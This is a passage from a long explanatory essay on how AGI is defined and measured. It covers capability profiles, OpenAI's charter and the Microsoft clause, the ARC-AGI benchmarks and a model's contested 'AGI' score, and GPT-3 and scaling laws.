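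A system with full marks everywhere scores 100 under every method, so the dispute over methods doesn't change the definition of AGI. It does affect claims about how close we are to AGI, such as the statement that we are "already halfway to AGI", which introduces Khoja and Hiscott's article. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total for much the same reason.

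### DeepMind's levels and profiles

The grid of levels and breadth that Morris and colleagues proposed at DeepMind in 2023 handles uneven ability differently. A system reaches a given level if it performs at that level on *most* cognitive tasks, so a "Competent AGI" has to match the median skilled adult on most of them and may be worse at the others. Physical skills are optional, but Morris and colleagues consider the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality, and this requirement is the main safeguard against a serious gap.

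They also change the human comparison group from task to task. They would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, and the same rule presumably applies to translating Korean or reading an X-ray. Nobody has trained for most skilled work, so nobody is as good as the median practitioner at most of it. A Competent AGI would therefore have a much wider range of skills than any single person, while Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately ask for only the range of one well-educated adult.

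Morris and colleagues judge capabilities rather than processes, so a general learning method does not make a system count as general. They classify AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, as superhuman but narrow.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at DeepMind list ten faculties and propose plotting a system's position on each one without combining the results. The list includes attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware, but would measure it separately. They want private test questions, an independent audit and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education who take the same tests as the AI systems under the same conditions. They criticize earlier proposals for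 lacking robust comparisons with people.

Burnell and colleagues would also test the whole product, including its built-in tools. An assistant with a good note-taking tool could then score well on memory, where Hendrycks and colleagues would give it a zero. Burnell and colleagues admit that this method makes a model appear more intelligent when someone attaches better software to it.

One of their milestones is a system that beats the human median on all ten faculties. This is a good deal harder than matching an average person, because well under half of people are above the median on all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be, but they are related, so the true share is larger. The paper profiles only imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests leave large gaps, especially in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

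### Paid work and profit

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is a higher bar than the abilities of a well-educated adult, because the systems have to do better than people at most paid work, including specialised jobs, and act with little supervision. Aguilera Briones points out that Hendrycks and colleagues never state whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues uses a definition close to OpenAI's but emphasises measurable performance instead of autonomy.

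Morris and colleagues would place the charter's standard at their "Exceptional" level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. They like that it doesn't depend on mechanism, but suspect that economic value leaves out parts of what people mean by intelligence, such as emotional understanding. Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could finish the assessment, because the list of jobs keeps growing.

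For several years the meaning of AGI also had legal consequences. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to decide a question worth so much money. In December 2024 The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

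The reported wording concerned the ability to make the money, so a system might have qualified before earning it. Somebody would then have had to estimate its future profits. Hendrycks and colleagues reject any such test because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. The figure made some sense as a way of dividing up revenue, however, because it marked the point at which investors would have received what OpenAI owed them, whatever had produced the profits.

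In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Six months later they removed the main financial reason for deciding whether it had. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the share as 20% and takes the phrase as a reference to the AGI clause. Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies. This is an inference, because OpenAI's announcement does not mention AGI, but the licence and the payments now have fixed dates, so it is hard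 to see what a declaration of AGI would still change.

### From a typical person to Einstein

Two of DeepMind's founders have described standards for AGI that differ even more. Shane Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do at least the kinds of cognitive task that people can typically do. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wants a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" (quoted in Goldfeder and colleagues). Hassabis has also suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

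The two similar-sounding descriptions can set different standards, because "humans can do" may refer to most people or to the best person who ever tried. Almost every well-educated adult would fail the 1911 test. A system could therefore score 100 under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, qualify as Minimal AGI and still not meet Hassabis's standard.

Passing would be impressive evidence of originality but not of breadth, because a system might rediscover general relativity and still be unable to follow a film. Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from, and the system might fail for lack of material. The developers would also have to exclude every later textbook, footnote and popular account, since a few stray sentences about curved space could reveal the answer.

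### Are humans general?

All these standards except the profit test compare machines with people, which Goldfeder and colleagues think is a mistake. They argue that evolution specialised us for surviving in the physical world and that we feel general only because we cannot see our blind spots. Walking is easy for us and hard for machines, while chess is the reverse. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is weak compared with an ordinary chess program. They say it is circular to define generality by what humans do and then hold humans up as the model of it.

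Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense. They consider the brain general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people never have unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their argument is stronger, because a cheap laptop with unlimited time and memory could also run any learning program, so this kind of generality is not special to people.

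The chess example is less convincing because it shows that human skill at chess is low compared with what is possible, not that human abilities are narrow. Carlsen can also cook a meal, read a contract and learn a card game from a friend's explanation, while a chess program can do none of these. People may be able to do only a tiny part of all possible tasks and still do far more of the tasks anybody cares about than any other animal can.

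Hendrycks and colleagues use people as the standard for the more modest reason that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. This reason doesn't require humans to be general in any absolute sense. The standard is also practical, because psychologists already know how to test people.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also handle tasks that humans can't. They would measure how quickly it learns new tasks. This takes learning into account, which a test of finished skills can miss, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important. Their objection exposes an omission in tests based on human abilities. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than any person can, but no intelligence test measures that ability. An AI system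 could acquire other abilities that people lack, including dangerous ones, without scoring higher on these tests.

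## ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

A high score on a test of skills a system already has may only show that its developer trained it on many similar questions. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills instead, and published a set of puzzles to test this. The third generation of these tests, ARC-AGI-3, was central to the September 2026 argument over whether AGI had arrived.

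### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet set up the foundation ARC Prize with Mike Knoop to run the tests. ARC Prize quotes the definition from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which equates a system's intelligence with its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Priors are what the system knows before it starts on a task, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond anything the system has met. Leaving out some weights, the score for one task is

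generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the overall score is an average over the tasks in the chosen scope. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new card game and neither began with any relevant knowledge. If one needed 10 rounds and the other 1,000, the first scores a hundred times higher on that task.

Unlike Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's would give no credit to a giant table of stored answers, because the table's builder put in every answer beforehand and the table never has to generalize. The same reasoning applies to a model whose developer raises its score by training it on a million practice questions.

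*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. A mathematician who takes thirty years to master a field and then transforms it is not obviously less intelligent than a quick learner who never uses the knowledge.

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Outsiders cannot apply Chollet's formula to a commercial model because they don't know everything that went into its training. The ARC tests avoid this problem by using tasks that need very little prior knowledge and should be new to the system.

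### Coloured grids and games without instructions

ARC-AGI-1, the original set, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. In one puzzle, each example shows green outlines on a black background, next to the same picture with some cells turned yellow. The solver has to infer from the examples alone that yellow fills every black area a green outline fully encloses, while an area with a gap in its outline stays black. The solver then gets a new grid of green outlines and has to produce the finished picture, correct in every cell.

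The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, look similar to those in ARC-AGI-1 but need several steps of reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an average human solving time of about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the examples with games. Each takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and nothing happens until the player presses a key or clicks a cell. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes the preview version of a game called ls20. The player moves around a map with four arrow keys and has a limited number of steps. One object on the map changes the shape of a key, and the exit opens only when the shape is right. The player has to discover all this, including that there is an exit. The only feedback is that the game moves on to the next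 level or, when the steps run out, restarts the current one. Level 2 adds objects that refill the supply of steps, level 3 makes the key's colour matter too, and by level 8 the player can see only part of the map.

The foundation scores each level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful person takes by the number the AI system takes, then squaring the result. A system that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one-fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

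Under these rules, extra actions lower the score sharply. A system that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as the person scores 25% for the game. One that matches the person on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. In official runs, the foundation also stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a system that scores near zero might have finished if allowed more actions.

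The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games describes what the testers managed between them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted it if at least two of them completed every level. Many individuals would have scored less than 100%, and the human baseline leaves out people who failed. The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles were easier for individuals. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the two people who took the private version scored 97% and 98%.

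### How the scores moved

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four models | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard setup, 99.9% with reasoning kept |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard setup, 100% with adapted setup |
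| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% standard setup |

The 3% figure comes from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports the November results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

Models trained only to predict text did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1, and according to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper the newest ones still did in March 2026. Scores rose when developers trained models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3, an early model of this kind, scored 87.5%, which started a smaller version of the later argument over whether AGI had arrived. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), whose subtitle is "OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI", examined whether the result showed intelligence or only the limits of the test. Four months after that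 score, o3 scored 3% on harder puzzles in the same format, which supports the view that the first result showed the test's limits.

The high scores on ARC-AGI-2 are also weaker evidence than they look. The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the number 3 as green in its reasoning. ARC's colour code does use green for 3, but the testers had supplied only numbers and had not mentioned ARC. The foundation therefore made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 substantially different from the public ones.

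In the summer of 2025, language models played such games badly, and simple exploring programs did better. When Rudakov and colleagues limited each program to 4,000 actions per game, random play solved six levels of the three private preview games and an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved five. Their own program, which does no learning, solved ten by mapping every screen it reached and heading for the nearest untried action. The winner of the preview contest, described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), used simple reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen. It completed 18 levels but needed about 256,000 actions and scored 12.58%.

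The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that in the spring of 2026 two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September, then did better than people by the test's own measure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that, when Astra could keep its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average.

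The way Astra played weakens the argument that a system built on a language model needs a separate, specially designed planner. Astra wrote compact notes on each game's rules and on where things were, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and worked out sequences of moves from them. In a separate trial, testers also let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols and wrote a script that compared its predictions with what happened on screen. Astra had built its own versions of the main parts of a MuZero-style agent, a world model and a search through it, while playing an unfamiliar game. Developers had trained Astra with reinforcement learning as well as on text, so this does not show that scaling up GPT-3 would have been enough.

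In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed the result as vindication after arguing for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He said the key question was how robust this ability is, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

### What the model remembers between moves

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same hidden games with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and determines what the model sees before each move. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes and discards the rest of its reasoning after every move. The second harness uses OpenAI features that keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the history when it grows too long.

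Without that memory, Astra's score depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed before each move, ranging from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With it, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with the extra reasoning switched off. So the standard setup was harder mostly because Astra had to write good notes.

OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six once it could keep its reasoning.

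ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of special harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on other games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness contained human ideas that happened to suit the first game. OpenAI's memory features are different because they help with any long task and contain no advice about ARC's games. The people who set the human baseline also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. The 99.9% figure is therefore fairer for a comparison with people.

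The standard score still measures something useful. A nurse handing over a ward has to work out what the next nurse needs to know, and a system that does this badly will be unreliable in any job that passes between workers. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard setup, and now publishes both scores. The choice of setup can change which company appears to be ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on the other setup, but Claude Fable 5.2 beat it by nearly nine points on the standard one.

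Neither setup tests continual learning, since a system can play every game perfectly and retain nothing afterwards. Cheap open models now do well too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that ran offline on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard. The system kept confirmed rules and rejected guesses in ordinary files and never adjusted the model's network during play. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 72.56% on the contest's private games. Evidently, a system can learn an unfamiliar game quickly without changing its network during use, though it might need such changes to remember a month of work.

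The test also leaves out most of the resources in Chollet's formula. It counts actions during the game but not the data the model was trained on, which for a leading model is far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It doesn't count money either. ARC Prize spent about $18,800 on the run that scored 99.9%, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for finishing. Astra matched people in the number of moves it needed to learn the games, but cost around twenty times as much.

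### Brockman, Huang and the ten tasks

OpenAI announced in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that people might later say AGI was created with this model. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports these remarks and quotes Jensen Huang of Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, as saying that "AGI has arrived". Brockman also stressed that Astra can operate a computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets faster than a person.

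ARC Prize, which created the test, called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people deal with. The foundation had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", The Next Web reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

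The AGI Society compared the evidence for Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation; Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen; and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine has to do the jobs people are paid for. Nobody had tried Astra on many of these. Its results on tests of practical work were uneven. OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which covers ordinary computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These figures don't show that Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which is how OpenAI's charter defines AGI.

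The comparison includes ten tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had agreed on for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. The tasks include following a new film well enough to explain the characters' motives, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Marcus and Brundage treated success on eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality, and Marcus cited the list in reply to Huang.

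This is a better test of breadth than ARC-AGI-3, because a system cannot pass by being good at one kind of puzzle. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant mainly to the video game task. But the list mixes ordinary competence with achievements that almost nobody manages, such as writing a prize-winning book or making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system that failed those two of the ten tasks could still reach eight, but only by passing all the others, including writing an Oscar-quality screenplay.

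The AGI Society also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger, unreleased model had generated the proposed proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The proposed proof is relevant to what OpenAI can build, but Brockman's claim was about Astra.

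Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that someone would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He expects there will never be a single test for AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

### The argument that AGI was already here

Four researchers at the University of California San Diego had made a more careful case in a *Nature* comment earlier in the year. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that the language models of the time already had general intelligence. Erika Johnson, who describes the article for the university, writes that they began by arguing that general intelligence does not have to be perfect, cover every possible task, work like a human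 mind or exceed human ability, because no individual person meets all of these standards.

They then set out three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary discoveries. Leading models had reached the first two. Few people reach the third, so it would be unfair to demand it of a machine. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people.

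They also answered common objections. They argued that people have false memories, much as models make things up. They also argued that a model can be intelligent without a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They could point to new problems that models had solved to answer the complaint that models only recombine their training data and so must fail on such problems.

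ARC-AGI-3, which came out that spring, is the best reply. A model that could win an olympiad medal scored 0.5% on games that members of the public typically finished in about eight minutes. The harness accounted for only part of this result. The four researchers object to critics who demand instant learning from machines, but that objection doesn't apply here, because people also needed several minutes to finish the games.

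The result also shows a weakness in their proposal to judge machines by the kinds of evidence we use for people. In people, mental abilities tend to go together, so someone who wins a medal in mathematics can almost certainly learn a simple game. A machine's abilities need not be linked this way. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made a similar point about Astra. She argued that a high score shows strong performance on that test but cannot by itself show that a system belongs in a different category of intelligence.

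Six months later Astra had removed much of this objection. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories, which suggests another. Chen and colleagues could answer that a person with severe amnesia may still reason, talk and solve problems as well as anybody, and that we don't deny such a person is intelligent. That seems right, but the same person would struggle to hold down most jobs. Someone who uses "AGI" to mean a kind of mind can therefore accept their conclusion, but someone who means a machine that could replace a worker has good reason not to.

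### A contested concept or a blurred edge

One possible reason the results did not settle the argument is that "AGI" is what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept. Competent speakers disagree endlessly about such concepts because the words for them praise things as well as describe them. Art is a standard example. Aguilera Briones thinks "intelligence" has several of the features Gallie listed but leaves open whether it has them all. One feature on Gallie's list is that the rival parties recognise a shared model case. If this explanation is right, more evidence about what systems can do will not end the dispute.

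Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, suggests a simpler explanation, that people are arguing about the boundary of AGI now because some systems have come near it. He compares AGI to the Bay Area. A driver leaving Chicago can set off in the right direction without knowing whether Santa Rosa is part of the Bay Area, and the exact boundary matters only when the driver is close. By this account, "AGI" was a perfectly usable word for years before its exact boundary mattered.

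Irving's comparison explains the timing better. Hardly anybody thought a chess program or GPT-3 was AGI, so the parties agreed about systems that were far from it. If the word had been hopelessly contested from the start, we would expect them to have disagreed about those too. Some of the disagreement over Astra was also factual. Anyone with access to the model can check Walsh's prediction about the eight-year-old, and somebody could run the tests missing from the AGI Society's comparison.

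The explanation that AGI is a contested concept fits other parts of the dispute better. Rebecca Johnson objected that OpenAI's charter makes economic value the threshold for intelligence and leaves out care, responsibility and ethical judgement, and no score on AutomationBench can resolve that objection. Chollet and the four San Diego researchers could agree on everything Astra has done and still disagree about whether learning quickly or performing well matters more.

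The comparison can account for this if drivers who say "the Bay Area" mean different places. If one means San Francisco and another means San Jose, they can share the road for two thousand miles before they discover that they disagree, and a car that has reached one driver's destination can still be an hour from the other's. Similarly, all definitions of AGI excluded the systems of 2020, but Astra comes close to meeting some of them and remains well short of others.

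The two explanations lead to different predictions. If people disagree because there are several nearby but separate boundaries, the argument should fade once a system is past all of them, able to learn any job in the usual time, remember it and make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, whereas if the concept is essentially contested, people will still be arguing then. Irving's explanation seems more likely to be right, because few of the objections to Astra in September 2026 would apply to such a machine. It is less useful to anyone who must make a decision before then, such as a regulator choosing when a rule should take effect, because they need an exact boundary while systems are still close to it.

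## GPT-3: what predicting text produced

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, but it could also translate, answer quiz questions and add numbers. It therefore became the main evidence that language models might lead to AGI. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI built GPT-3 and what it could do.

### From text to a prediction

GPT-3 processes text as tokens, which are common words and pieces of words. A token averages about 0.7 of an English word. For each token in its vocabulary, the network stores a list of 12,288 numbers, called a vector, which training gradually adjusts.

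The vectors pass through 96 layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. It calculates three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To update a token's vector, it compares the token's query with its own key and those of earlier tokens, and turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. In "The boiler broke because it", the weights for "it" might be 0.8 on "boiler", 0.15 on "broke" and 0.05 on the rest, so the vector for "it" would take on mostly information about the boiler. Each layer makes 96 such comparisons in parallel, with different queries and keys. The second part then processes each vector separately.

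After the last layer, GPT-3 uses the final token's vector to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers call this design a transformer.

Training needs a number for how bad the predictions are, called the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". For each token, the developers look up the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, and take the negative natural logarithm. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

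| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The loss is the average of the last column, about 2.61. If adjusting the network raises the probability of "chocolate" from 2% to 4%, the loss falls to about 2.38. Some writers call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

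GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and Brown and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which they filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from web pages that people had linked to, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. They reused text more often from the sources they considered better, so training went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

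### Learning from examples in the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to each new task by training it further on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues left the network unchanged and put the task into the prompt. A "zero-shot" prompt contains only an instruction, a "one-shot" prompt adds one worked example, and a "few-shot" prompt adds as many as fit within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,400 words), typically 10 to 100.

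In one test, GPT-3 had to recover words that had random symbols inserted between their letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" for "succession". It recovered 8% of the words from an instruction alone, 45% after one example and 67% after a hundred. Brown and colleagues infer that GPT-3 learned the task from the prompt, because it rarely succeeded without examples and such puzzles are unlikely to be common on the web. For tasks in general, they leave open whether the network learns something new or recognises something from its training.

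In another test, GPT-3 had to spell reversed words forwards. It scored below 1% no matter how many examples it was given. This is partly because the network receives most words as large tokens rather than as separate letters.

The arithmetic tests used 2,000 random problems of each kind. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 gave exactly the right answer this often:

| Problem | Addition | Subtraction |
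|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| Three digits | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| Four digits | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| Five digits | 9–10% | 9–10% |

A version with 13 billion parameters solved the two-digit problems only about half the time and every other kind less than 10% of the time. To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched its training text for the three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the subtractions. Many wrong answers also looked like failures to carry a 1, a mistake that someone working out the sum would make.

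But GPT-3 had not learned a reliable method either. If it had made independent mistakes at a constant rate per digit, 80% accuracy on three-digit additions would imply about 75% on four-digit ones, far above the actual result. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) cites evidence that models' accuracy at arithmetic is closely tied to how often the numbers appear in text. For example, GPT-3 could add 12345678 and 87654321. It probably had parts of a procedure that worked best on familiar numbers.

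Its other results were just as uneven. It answered 71.2% of the questions in a trivia test without looking anything up, which equalled or beat systems built for the task. It scored 65.2% on word analogies from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, where the average applicant had scored 57%. People who read 200-word news articles could tell GPT-3's from real ones only 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. But GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

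### Scaling laws and Gwern's hypothesis

A few months before GPT-3, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computation, data and parameters. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes, partly to see whether the curve would continue. It did, with only small deviations over another hundredfold increase in computation. The fitted formula is

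loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the computation used in training, in units of a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. GPT-3 used about 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much would give 1.24.

The curve made progress predictable, but it also showed how much computation further progress would take. Ten times the computation lowers the loss by only about 10%, and halving the loss would take nearly two million times as much. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on what a lower loss brings.

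Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* made the strongest early case that predicting text leads to general intelligence. Early in training, a model can lower its loss by learning that "e" is more common than "z", then which words exist, and then which words tend to appear together. The remaining errors involve harder things, such as who in a story is still alive, or whether ice cream melts or freezes in a freezer. These errors are rare and hardly affect the average loss. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", rather than guessing, would lower a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. But a model can remove the last of these errors only by getting the facts and the reasoning right, so Gwern concluded that predicting text as well as people can would require understanding it as well as they do.

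Gwern also suggested why a large network would not just memorise. Storing a few thousand sums takes less space than a general method of addition, so a small network with little data will store them. With enough varied text, there are too many sums to store, and the simplest way to predict them is to add. GPT-3's arithmetic looks like that of a network partway between memorising and adding.

Gwern acknowledged in the essay that even if perfect prediction requires intelligence, training might never achieve it. There might not be enough text, or a network might keep absorbing trivia without ever learning to reason. Gwern's answer was essentially that GPT-3 had worked and that gains from scale had not yet slowed. A May 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, reported that they still had not.

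The essay overstates how much GPT-3 improved on GPT-2. It says the loss halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second appears to be in natural-logarithm units. In those units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was closer to a quarter.

DeepMind made a larger correction in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues. The paper splits the loss into three parts: a floor of 1.69 that no model can get below, a part that shrinks as the network grows, and a part that shrinks as the training text grows. By its formula, GPT-3's limited size adds about 0.06 to the loss and its limited data about 0.25. The constants are rough and come from different training text, but they imply that making GPT-3 bigger without more text would have achieved little. DeepMind tested the idea with Chinchilla, a model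 with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It outperformed a model four times its size that had used the same amount of computation. Scaling therefore required much more text as well as more processors.

Sceptics accepted the curve but doubted what it would bring. *Larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished essay, predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, though they might one day be subsystems of an AGI. The first prediction now looks wrong, but it has not been tested cleanly because developers did more to later models than make them bigger.

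### Layers, weights and written steps

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave a more specific reason for doubt in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020). Byrnes thought GPT-3 had captured humanlike concepts and could combine them, but questioned how far it could get with them.

GPT-3 puts every token through 96 layers, however hard the problem. Byrnes suggested that this might reproduce roughly the first tenth of a second of the brain's search for an explanation, with no way of continuing the search. A person who can't at first find a camouflaged animal in a picture can keep looking until they see it.

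Byrnes also doubted that a transformer could learn a new concept from a single explanation in its training text. A physics student who reads one good explanation of quantum capacitance can absorb the concept, then use it to understand the next one. Byrnes expected a transformer to learn the concept only if its training text used it often enough. An explanation in the prompt affects only the network's temporary calculations. Byrnes thought such explanations could take the network a couple of steps beyond the concepts people commonly use, but that to go further it would have to build each new idea into its weights, the parameters that training adjusts.

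Byrnes had very low confidence in all this, and in 2023 he added a warning that readers should not assume he still agreed with most of it. One of the argument's two parts has held up better than the other.

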